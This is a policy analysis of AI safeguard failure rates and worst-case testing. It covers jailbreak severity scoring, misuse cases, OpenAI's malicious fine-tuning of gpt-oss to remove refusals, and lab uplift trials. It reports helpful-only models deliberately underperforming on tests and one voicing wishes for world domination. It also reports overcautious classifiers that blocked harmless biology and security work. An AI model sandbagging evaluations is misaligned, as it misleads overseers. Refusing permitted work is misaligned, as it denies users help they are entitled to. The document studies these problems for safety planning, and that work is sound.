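A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers could get hold of it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at level 0, however reliable or well known it is. Reviewers may raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

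Anthropic illustrates the idea with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak with the same result today would score 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

Even if a model's safeguards break at a steady rate, the risk can fall as other tools catch up with the model or rise as it pulls ahead of them. This is a good reason to report severity alongside the number of breaks. Judging severity against other tools is also convenient for Anthropic, which had just spent two weeks arguing that a well-publicized jailbreak of its model added nothing to existing tools. An outside tester should make the comparison, because it requires judging what the model can do without its safeguards and what other available models can do, and a developer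 defending its own product has an incentive to judge both in its own favor.

The scale covers only cyberattacks. It would be harder to apply to biology, where testing whether an answer lets someone do more than existing tools allow could require building part of a weapon.

### Misuse of released models

Tests show what people can do when invited to break a model. Records of actual misuse are messier, but they include people who wanted to do harm.

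According to State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model to carry out 80 to 90% of a cyberattack campaign. Anthropic's safeguards failed to prevent this misuse, although the company did detect it.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes further attempts to misuse its AI, by actors ranging from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Associated Press, via ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for Claude to help write a grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposed research would have altered how well the virus spreads and evades immunity.

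That case is hard to classify. Anthropic acknowledges that such research could lead to better vaccines, and a terrorist probably wouldn't start by applying for scientific funding. The safeguard stopped useful work if the applicant was an honest scientist and prevented serious harm if not. A company that sees only the conversation often can't tell which of these happened.

Only one of the cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models, and in that case a group tried to copy a model's abilities. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Anthropic says its 2025 models were far too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, and that it can no longer say this of its current ones. So the fact that weaker models caused no biological disaster is poor evidence about the safeguards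 on today's models, because the weaker models might have been harmless even without safeguards.

OpenAI's safeguards have failed too. Constantin reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons after a model upgrade in summer 2025, and that biology experts judged some of the answers "dangerously accurate". Most people who ask about poisons presumably don't intend to use them. But this failure is worse in one respect than a jailbreak that takes an expert a week to find, because ordinary users got accurate answers through normal use.

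How many terrorists are trying to misuse AI is also in dispute. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into its combat and daily operations. But according to an article from the Combating Terrorism Center, many of the expected threats are still hypothetical, and terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt over sophisticated innovations.

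Evidence that terrorists use AI is not evidence that they get past safeguards, because an armed group can get a lot out of a chatbot without asking for anything a safeguard is supposed to block. The skeptics' argument is strongest for biological weapons, which are unreliable and hard to make. It is weaker for jailbreaks, because a reusable one costs $58, less than most of the equipment an armed group buys.

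No one can calculate a failure rate from these cases. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical misuse. Successful attackers who went unnoticed don't appear in the report. A company would need to know how many people seriously tried, but it knows only about those it catches.

### Stolen and copied models

Jailbreak tests don't measure how likely someone is to steal a model's weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) summarizes panel discussions in which participants treated weight theft as a strategic and geopolitical risk, partly because many kinds of actors could adapt a stolen model or turn it into a weapon. That judgment is about how bad a theft would be, so planners can't derive a probability from it.

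Any public count of stolen models is a minimum. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and a government that stole a model would have good reasons not to announce it. A developer therefore has to estimate this part of p from how well its security holds up when professionals attack it and how much spies and criminals would want the model.

People can also reproduce some of a model's abilities in another model without taking the original's files, a practice called distillation. The one case in Anthropic's report that involved its newest class of models was a distillation campaign, which Anthropic described as "industrial-scale" and "covert". The copy wouldn't be as good as the original in every respect, but, as with a stolen model, Anthropic's classifiers and account bans wouldn't apply to it.

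Better protection against jailbreaks may make stealing or copying a model more attractive to people who can no longer get what they want through the public service.

### What would settle the rate

Developers won't soon have a long enough track record to show that catastrophic failures are rare. In the worked example, withholding the model became worthwhile when the chance of a catastrophic failure reached 5% per release. To show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 5%, a developer would need about 59 releases in a row without a catastrophe. Even cheap preparation stopped being worthwhile below 0.25%, and showing that the chance is that low would take about 1,200 such releases.

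Even those numbers are too optimistic, because they come from counting every release as an equal test. Newer models are more capable, and the same attackers and jailbreaks can affect several models at once.

Estimating three numbers separately is more practical: how many people seriously try to misuse a model, how many of them get past the safeguards, and how many of those get help that matters before someone stops them. Public testing is best at measuring the second, while measuring the third requires tests without safeguards. Companies have the best information about the first but publish only selected cases. Monthly counts of banned accounts and confirmed jailbreaks, sorted by severity, would help a lot, even if they missed the attackers nobody noticed. Anthropic has promised to quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its threat reports with officials before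 publishing them, so some of this information may already be reaching people who could compile it.

Researchers can also try to forecast rare failures from small tests. Some queries are much more likely than others to produce a harmful answer, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates that probability for each query in a small test. With 1,000 queries, for example, the researchers can measure how much the probability rises between the worst 1% of queries and the worst 0.1%. They then extend the trend to predict the probability for the worst 0.001%. A developer would expect to see a query that bad only once the model had received about 100,000 queries.

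When the risk at 90,000 queries was predicted from only 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size, but less helpful for choosing between precautions. If a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, the true risk could be too low to justify even the $5 million plan in the worked example, or high enough to justify withholding the model. The method is also better suited to rare accidents than to determined attackers, because it extends a pattern found in the testers' queries, and someone who invents a new kind of jailbreak is sending a different kind of query.

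In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026) imagine that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack has happened and work backwards to its causes. They examine how particular mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, sketch two hypothetical scenarios, and make nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. They also warn that companies need to act now, according to Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*.

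Published predictions that could turn out to be wrong are better than the usual threat scenario, which its author can always adjust afterwards. After an attack, people could check whether planners had been defending against the wrong kind of failure. But predictions about how the first attack will happen are hard to test until it happens. If ten years passed without an attack, planners would not know whether the safeguards had held or nobody competent had tried, and a single attack would be little evidence of how often to expect another.

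People who trust AI safeguards and people who want to plan for the worst disagree about how often safeguards fail. To learn the rate before a disaster, they would need to make predictions that could be proved wrong without one. For example, they could bet on whether outside testers will find a universal jailbreak for less than $1,000 in any of the five leading models within three months of release. They could also bet on whether anyone will report a jailbreak at one of the top two severity levels within a year, as scored by independent testers. People who trust the safeguards should assign low probabilities to both events, and people who want to plan for the worst should assign higher ones. Some of them would have to change their estimates within a year.

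## Whether tests without safeguards find the worst case

A developer that knew exactly how often its safeguards fail would still have to estimate what an attacker could do with the model once they failed. Tests without safeguards are meant to provide that estimate. They are useful for worst-case planning only if the testers get about as much out of the model as an attacker would, and if they test a capability an attacker needs.

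Testing a model without its safeguards may not find the worst case. Someone who has the model's weights can train it to be better at causing harm, while most testers only remove its refusals. Attackers may also have years to work on the model, with better tools than the testers had. And most tests consist of written questions, although making a biological weapon takes laboratory work.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

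In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried, before the release, to make the larger model as dangerous as an attacker could. They called this approach malicious fine-tuning.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who knows machine learning, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

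The last assumption depends more on skill than on money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, which the imagined attacker might afford. But this estimate excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

The researchers began by rewarding the model for complying with requests it had learned to refuse. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model still did well on a standard science test. They then trained one version further in biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and another in hacking, using security puzzles. They left out a third risk that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because the model was far from dangerous in that area.

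OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own o3. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help with making a known biological threat. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was below the threshold too.

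The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, by a small margin.

One of OpenAI's biology tests required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%.

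The retrained model was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had given it extra training on this. On ProtocolQA, a test of this skill, every model scored below the median expert's score of 42%.

Training for hacking made little difference. The original model had never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much either, and the model didn't try to use it in 74% of cases. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused tools or gave up too soon. It scored below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

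The researchers also tried other ways of improving the hacking scores, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but somebody would probably notice them on a live system.

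Another result is relevant to whether data filtering would still protect a model whose weights were stolen. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Halving the data therefore seems to have provided little protection, and restoring the missing half might not help an attacker much, although the researchers didn't test this.

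### Untrained rivals and old baselines

OpenAI didn't give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could do with those models.

This omission makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. If the same training had raised DeepSeek R1's scores by five points, gpt-oss's lead on SecureBio's tests would have disappeared. The study therefore supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the abilities already available to attackers, and the missing training strengthens that conclusion.

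It is less helpful to someone planning defenses against a biological attack, who needs to know how dangerous the most dangerous available model is. An attacker can choose any of the four open-weight models, and OpenAI tried to find the worst case for only one.

The comparison with o3 has a different weakness, which is that OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold partly because of similar tests. If those tests miss something an attacker could do with o3, they could miss it in gpt-oss too. A score below o3's would then show that gpt-oss was less capable, but not that either model was safe.

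The baselines are also old. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Whether a model does better or worse than one from early 2025 is little evidence about a model of that kind. Newer open-weight models have probably reduced how much gpt-oss itself adds to what attackers can already get. But a developer releasing a stronger model today would have to repeat the whole exercise against current rivals.

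### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to check its method before the release. One of them, METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its account in October 2025.

The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked from an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on a retrained version of o4-mini. It did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss.

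METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using. This one test might therefore determine whether a model counted as High.

In response, OpenAI fixed errors in ProtocolQA that had inflated models' scores, and retested all the models. It gave gpt-oss more training on faulty laboratory procedures. It also described its imagined attacker more clearly, and reported how refusals affected the results and whether the model did better with more computing power per question.

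METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and had METR remove a comparison of what the draft and the published paper said on this subject.

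OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. OpenAI reported acting on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all outside reviewers. It turned down one to let the model attempt every test several times and keep the best attempt, because it expected little further improvement.

The changes improved the study, especially the repair of ProtocolQA. But METR could suggest only what OpenAI could do in about three weeks, and an attacker who downloads gpt-oss can take longer than that.

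### Better techniques after the test

People can find better ways to use a model without changing its weights. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model better software to work with, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

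Treating the 5% as an upper bound would have been a serious error. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that no test can establish an upper bound on what a model can do. For example, a model that narrowly fails at each part of a task might learn the missing parts from a user's instructions or examples.

They are less pessimistic about misuse by people than about AI systems that act on their own. A human attacker can't use an ability without getting it out of the model, so testers only have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, rather than find everything the model could do.

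OpenAI was probably more capable than most attackers when it tested gpt-oss. It used its own training software and data from earlier biology projects, and it knew how the model had been built. But now that the weights are public, attackers can work on the model for as long as they like, with help from newer models that weren't available to OpenAI in 2025.

An attacker may not have to pay for the improvement. METR pointed out that OpenAI's study didn't cover the case where a well-funded biology company retrains gpt-oss for legitimate research and publishes the result. Such a company could have more money and better data than the attacker OpenAI imagined.

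Testers of a hosted model can keep their advantage longer because outsiders don't have the weights. Barnett and Thiergart stress that the test results therefore depend on security. They expect evaluators to do better than amateurs but doubt that evaluators can match a government with large resources and its own specialists.

### How removing refusals can change a model

OpenAI could remove gpt-oss's refusals without lowering its scores on standard question sets, much as FAR.AI had found with its multiple-choice chemistry questions.

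Other behavior can change a lot. In 2026, researchers examined five models that companies or hobbyists had made helpful-only, including versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Several of the changes they found could distort a test of dangerous abilities.

The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused many harmful requests, which would make it look less capable than it was. The researchers gave the helpful-only Opus 4.5 simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. It deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary version, which often recognized the setup as a test and ignored the incentive. Most dangerous-capability tests don't include such a goal, but a tester who gave the model an elaborate role to play might trigger the same behavior by accident.

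Most of the helpful-only models also agreed with users who expressed delusions. In a biology trial, a model like that might go along with a participant's bad plan when the ordinary model would have pointed out the mistake. The participant would then do worse, and the testers might conclude that the model wasn't much help.

Some changes could instead make a model look more dangerous. Three of the five modified models showed signs of bad intentions unrelated to the user's request. One, a version of a Qwen model, suggested crimes to users and said it wanted world domination. This would be alarming in a test of whether a model would cause harm by itself, but the original model might not behave that way.

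The researchers produced many of the same problems by training three ordinary models to comply with harmful requests. Models trained on the same amount of harmless material did not become noticeably malicious, so further training alone was not the cause.

The researchers also reduced most of the side effects by writing a description of the character a helpful-only model should have and training models on it along with the harmful requests. The models became more consistent and showed less malice, though they still often agreed with delusions. The versions also trained on invented documents about this character deliberately underperformed more often than before. A developer that fixes one side effect should therefore check for the others again.

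Testers can give the ordinary and helpful-only versions the same difficult but harmless questions. If the helpful-only version does worse, removing the refusals has probably damaged it. Testers can also run several versions and take the best score, as Anthropic did for Opus 5, so that a single bad copy doesn't determine the result. Neither check would catch a side effect that appears only with harmful requests, and the ordinary version can't serve as a comparison for those because it refuses them.

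### From test scores to laboratory work

A model may answer biology questions well and still be of little use to a novice doing laboratory work. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Nobody knew how much this would help a novice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public attempt to measure how much AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The research organization Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight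 weeks in summer 2025.

Using a harmless virus, participants had to carry out five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list. The AI models ran without safety classifiers. Their trained refusals were presumably still in place, but those matter less when the tasks are harmless.

The trial mainly measured whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people less likely to complete all three, and the trial gave no evidence that it helped them do so.

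AI looked more helpful on individual tasks. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. People with AI also got further in almost every procedure, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

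So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. One or two lucky participants could swing the result, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

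The participants may also have used the AI badly. They had only four hours of training with it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks and get help from other people. But they would also have to connect all the steps, find a laboratory and buy the materials, the last two of which Active Site provided. METR doesn't know whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

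In November 2026, a closer look at the records changed how one part of the result should be interpreted. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how SecureBio and the research organization RAND reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI. They focused on a task that required people to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them before doing the laboratory work.

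In the AI group, 60 people asked for materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

That makes the success rate among people with a workable plan 41%, rather than the 21% it would be if all 56 had chosen correctly. Wrong advice from the AI therefore explains some failures that people had blamed on poor laboratory skills. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the plan right may also have been better in the laboratory.

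Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger effect, but how much larger is unknown.

Some biologists had already doubted that inexperience would stop an attacker. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, many more than Hong and colleagues had expected. But only 6.6% of the same group completed all the core tasks, so basic skills weren't enough for most people.

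A much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory was also inconclusive. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent three days on a standard exercise with bacteria, some using ChatGPT and others using only the internet. ChatGPT seemed to help slightly, but ten people are too few to be sure.

Trials using computer-based tasks have found larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI alone often did better than novices using it, so many participants were not using the model to its full ability.

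Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement came "despite existing model safeguards", so the result is a lower limit on what the same people could have done with helpful-only models. It also suggests that the safeguards blocked little of what these tasks required.

The improvement was less impressive in absolute terms. A commentary called *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. (These rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, somewhat below the headline ratio.) A person who gets 17% of the answers right is still wrong most of the time, and a single wrong answer can make a weapons project fail.

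These trials suggest that test scores overstated how much 2025 models could help a beginner in a laboratory. They don't show that the same is true of 2026 models, and they didn't include experienced scientists, who can spot bad advice and already know how to use the equipment. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

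Computer-based tests still have some value. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish one model from another. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. A developer could use those tasks to decide which models most need a laboratory trial.

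A trial like Active Site's can't be run for every model. It cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and companies released four new leading models while it was under way. METR suggests running a large trial about twice a year and using it to check what the results of faster tests mean.

### How large a safety margin would have to be

Developers can reply that they don't need to find the exact worst case. They can leave a safety margin by adding stronger safeguards before a model's score reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic does something similar when it applies its CB-1 safeguards to a model without being certain that the model has crossed the threshold.

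Adding a safety margin works well if the margin is at least as large as the gap between what testers measure and what an attacker could get. The evidence on that gap varies widely.

| What changed | Result before | Result after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software for GPT-4 Turbo, one attempt at each flaw | 5% | 71% | 66 points (14-fold) |
| Better software for GPT-4 Turbo, several attempts | 5% | 100% | 95 points (20-fold) |
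| Other methods of improving gpt-oss at hacking | – | – | At most 4 points |
| A workable plan for every novice who asked for DNA (hypothetical) | 20% | Up to 41% | 21 points (2-fold) |

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can exploit 60% of the flaws in a hacking test. To allow for a four-point improvement, the developer would add safeguards once a model scored 56%, but allowing for a 14-fold improvement would mean adding them at about 4%. Nearly every useful coding model would then count as dangerous, so the test would no longer help the developer tell them apart.

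GPT-4 Turbo is an extreme case because the early test gave the model poor tools. A developer that has already provided good tools, several attempts and specialist training can justify a smaller margin. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss. If OpenAI's threshold on ProtocolQA was the experts' score of 54%, the retrained model was at least 12 points below it. A 12-point gap is three times the largest gain in hacking that OpenAI got from its other methods, but less than a fifth of the gain GPT-4 Turbo got from better software.

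A sensible margin would therefore depend on how hard the testers tried and whether their last efforts were still raising the score. If another month of work adds ten points, they haven't found the limit. Once the score stops rising, they may have reached the limit, or they may have run out of ideas and someone else could still raise it next year.

Laboratory trials need a margin too. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it raises the share of novices completing Active Site's core tasks by 15 percentage points. The trial found no increase. But at the top of the plausible range for the main result, AI would have raised the share from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of almost 11 points, which is still below the threshold. If better advice then doubled the number of people who succeeded, as it may have in the DNA task, the share would reach about 34%, an increase of 28 points. A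 margin that only accounts for the trial's small size would therefore not cover a year of progress in AI.

The margin must also last as long as the decision that depends on it. A developer can retest a hosted model every six months, so its margin has to cover only the improvements people might make before the next test. An open-weight model needs a margin for every technique anyone will ever use on it, because the developer can't withdraw the model. I don't think any published result shows how large that margin would have to be.

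Outsiders can check how far a model is from a danger threshold only if they know the threshold. OpenAI published gpt-oss's scores and compared them with those of experts and other models, but it kept its thresholds for High capability private. Readers can therefore see how far the model fell short of the experts, but not how close it came to OpenAI's thresholds.

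## What worst-case planning costs

A developer that leaves a wide safety margin also blocks a lot of harmless work. Anthropic did this deliberately when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It also said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

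When users triggered a classifier in Anthropic's own apps, the app switched to Opus 4.8 for the answer and notified them of the switch. API customers got a refusal instead, unless they had set up the switch themselves.

Complaints began within a day, and Claburn (2026) collected several in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched models at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one where the only input was "hello!". The immunologist Derya Unutmaz found that the word "cancer" set off the biology safeguard. Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé. "What is protein?" also triggered a downgrade, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic soon acknowledged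 that it had made the safeguards too strict.

### How 5% of sessions can be most of a biologist's work

The average rate over all users can be low even when the rate for a small group is very high. In an invented example, biologists, chemists and security workers account for 3% of a model's million sessions.

| Users | Sessions | Share blocked | Sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists and chemists | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 |
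| Security workers | 10,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Everyone else | 970,000 | 1% | 9,700 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 3.6% | 35,700 |

The company could truthfully say that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions, while a biologist runs into them in nine sessions out of ten.

Fable 5's actual rates also depended heavily on the kind of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gathers results from independent testers, and Digital Applied (2026) cites a figure for coding tasks from Anthropic's June system card.

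| Work | Share blocked or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
| Average session, according to Anthropic | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's set of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 20.9% of attempts |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI tested Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions, some of which classifiers blocked. Fable 5 scored 93% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. When each block counted as a wrong answer, it scored 56% and ranked 94th. The classifiers must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions.

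Long tasks also give the classifiers more chances to make a mistake. Anthropic warns on a support page that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block. Suppose each document has an independent 0.5% chance of setting off a classifier. A task with five documents then has a 2.5% chance of being interrupted, while a task with 100 has a 39% chance. As people give models longer jobs, the same classifier will interrupt a larger share of those jobs.

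Another Fable 5 safeguard, aimed at people using the model to develop rival AI systems, had an even more concentrated effect. Claburn reports that Anthropic estimated it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations used Claude as much as the average customer, the safeguard would affect roughly 30% of their traffic or more. They may well be heavier users, which would make the share smaller.

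At first, Anthropic didn't tell users when this safeguard weakened the model's answers. AI researchers and developers began objecting within hours of the release, according to Fortune (2026), and Anthropic made the safeguard visible a day later. A hidden safeguard can do harm far beyond the answers it weakens, because any user who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether the safeguard caused it.

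### Security workers

Defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. To stop malware, for example, a defender has to find out how it works. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that American students made while defending computer systems in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware, but none of those about reading ordinary system logs.

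The researchers counted vague answers as refusals, and newer models may behave differently. Their finding about authorization is less likely to be out of date. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorized defenders, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the gap wasn't mainly due to students mentioning authorization when they asked for something sensitive.

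Attackers also claim to be defenders, and a model can't check who is telling the truth. Honest users therefore can't reliably get past a safeguard by explaining who they are, so the developer has to verify their identity outside the conversation.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's security team first tried a leading American model, but the model's safeguards interfered. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and used it to analyze more than 17,000 traces the attacker had left. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, considers models that refuse such work dangerous to rely on in an emergency.

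David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American companies shouldn't restrict their models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. His argument is strong for tasks that GLM 5.2 does equally well, because attackers can download GLM 5.2 too. But having GLM 5.2 available also reduced the harm that safeguards did to Hugging Face, which lost time but still got the analysis done. Neither attackers nor honest users have a substitute for the most capable model, so the case for safeguards is strongest there, but false positives also do the most harm.

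### The August loosening

On August 7, Anthropic announced changes that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. The changes let Fable 5 help more often with questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and with doctors' clinical work.

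The classifier still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An 85% cut in blocked requests can leave a virologist no better off. If 850 of every 1,000 blocked requests were about blood tests and homework and the other 150 came from research laboratories, the new classifier could cut blocks by 85% by letting through only the first group, without helping a single laboratory. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

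Anthropic expected the original settings to frustrate biologists. It chose them because developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The improved classifier arrived about two months after the launch, so people with basic biology questions waited about as long as all users might have waited for the model, and researchers waited longer. In the meantime, some users also lost work when sessions stopped mid-task, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

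Almost every blocked user is harmless because very few people are planning an attack. Suppose that ten of a million biology sessions belong to would-be attackers, and a strict classifier stops all ten but also blocks 900,000 harmless sessions. If each of those blocks costs the user $1 in lost time, the classifier costs users $90,000 for each attacker it stops. If each attacker had a one in 100,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage, stopping one would avert $100,000 of expected harm, only slightly more than the cost to users.

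Suppose a more precise classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless sessions. If it still stops all ten attackers, the cost falls to $13,500 per attacker stopped. Even if it missed seven of them, the $765,000 it saved users would exceed the $700,000 of added expected harm. But if a successful attack would do $1 trillion in damage, missing one attacker would add $10 million of expected harm, and the stricter classifier would be the better choice.

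Whether to loosen a safeguard depends on how many dangerous requests the new version misses and how many harmless ones it lets through. Anthropic reported that its new classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement did not include miss rates from before and after the change.

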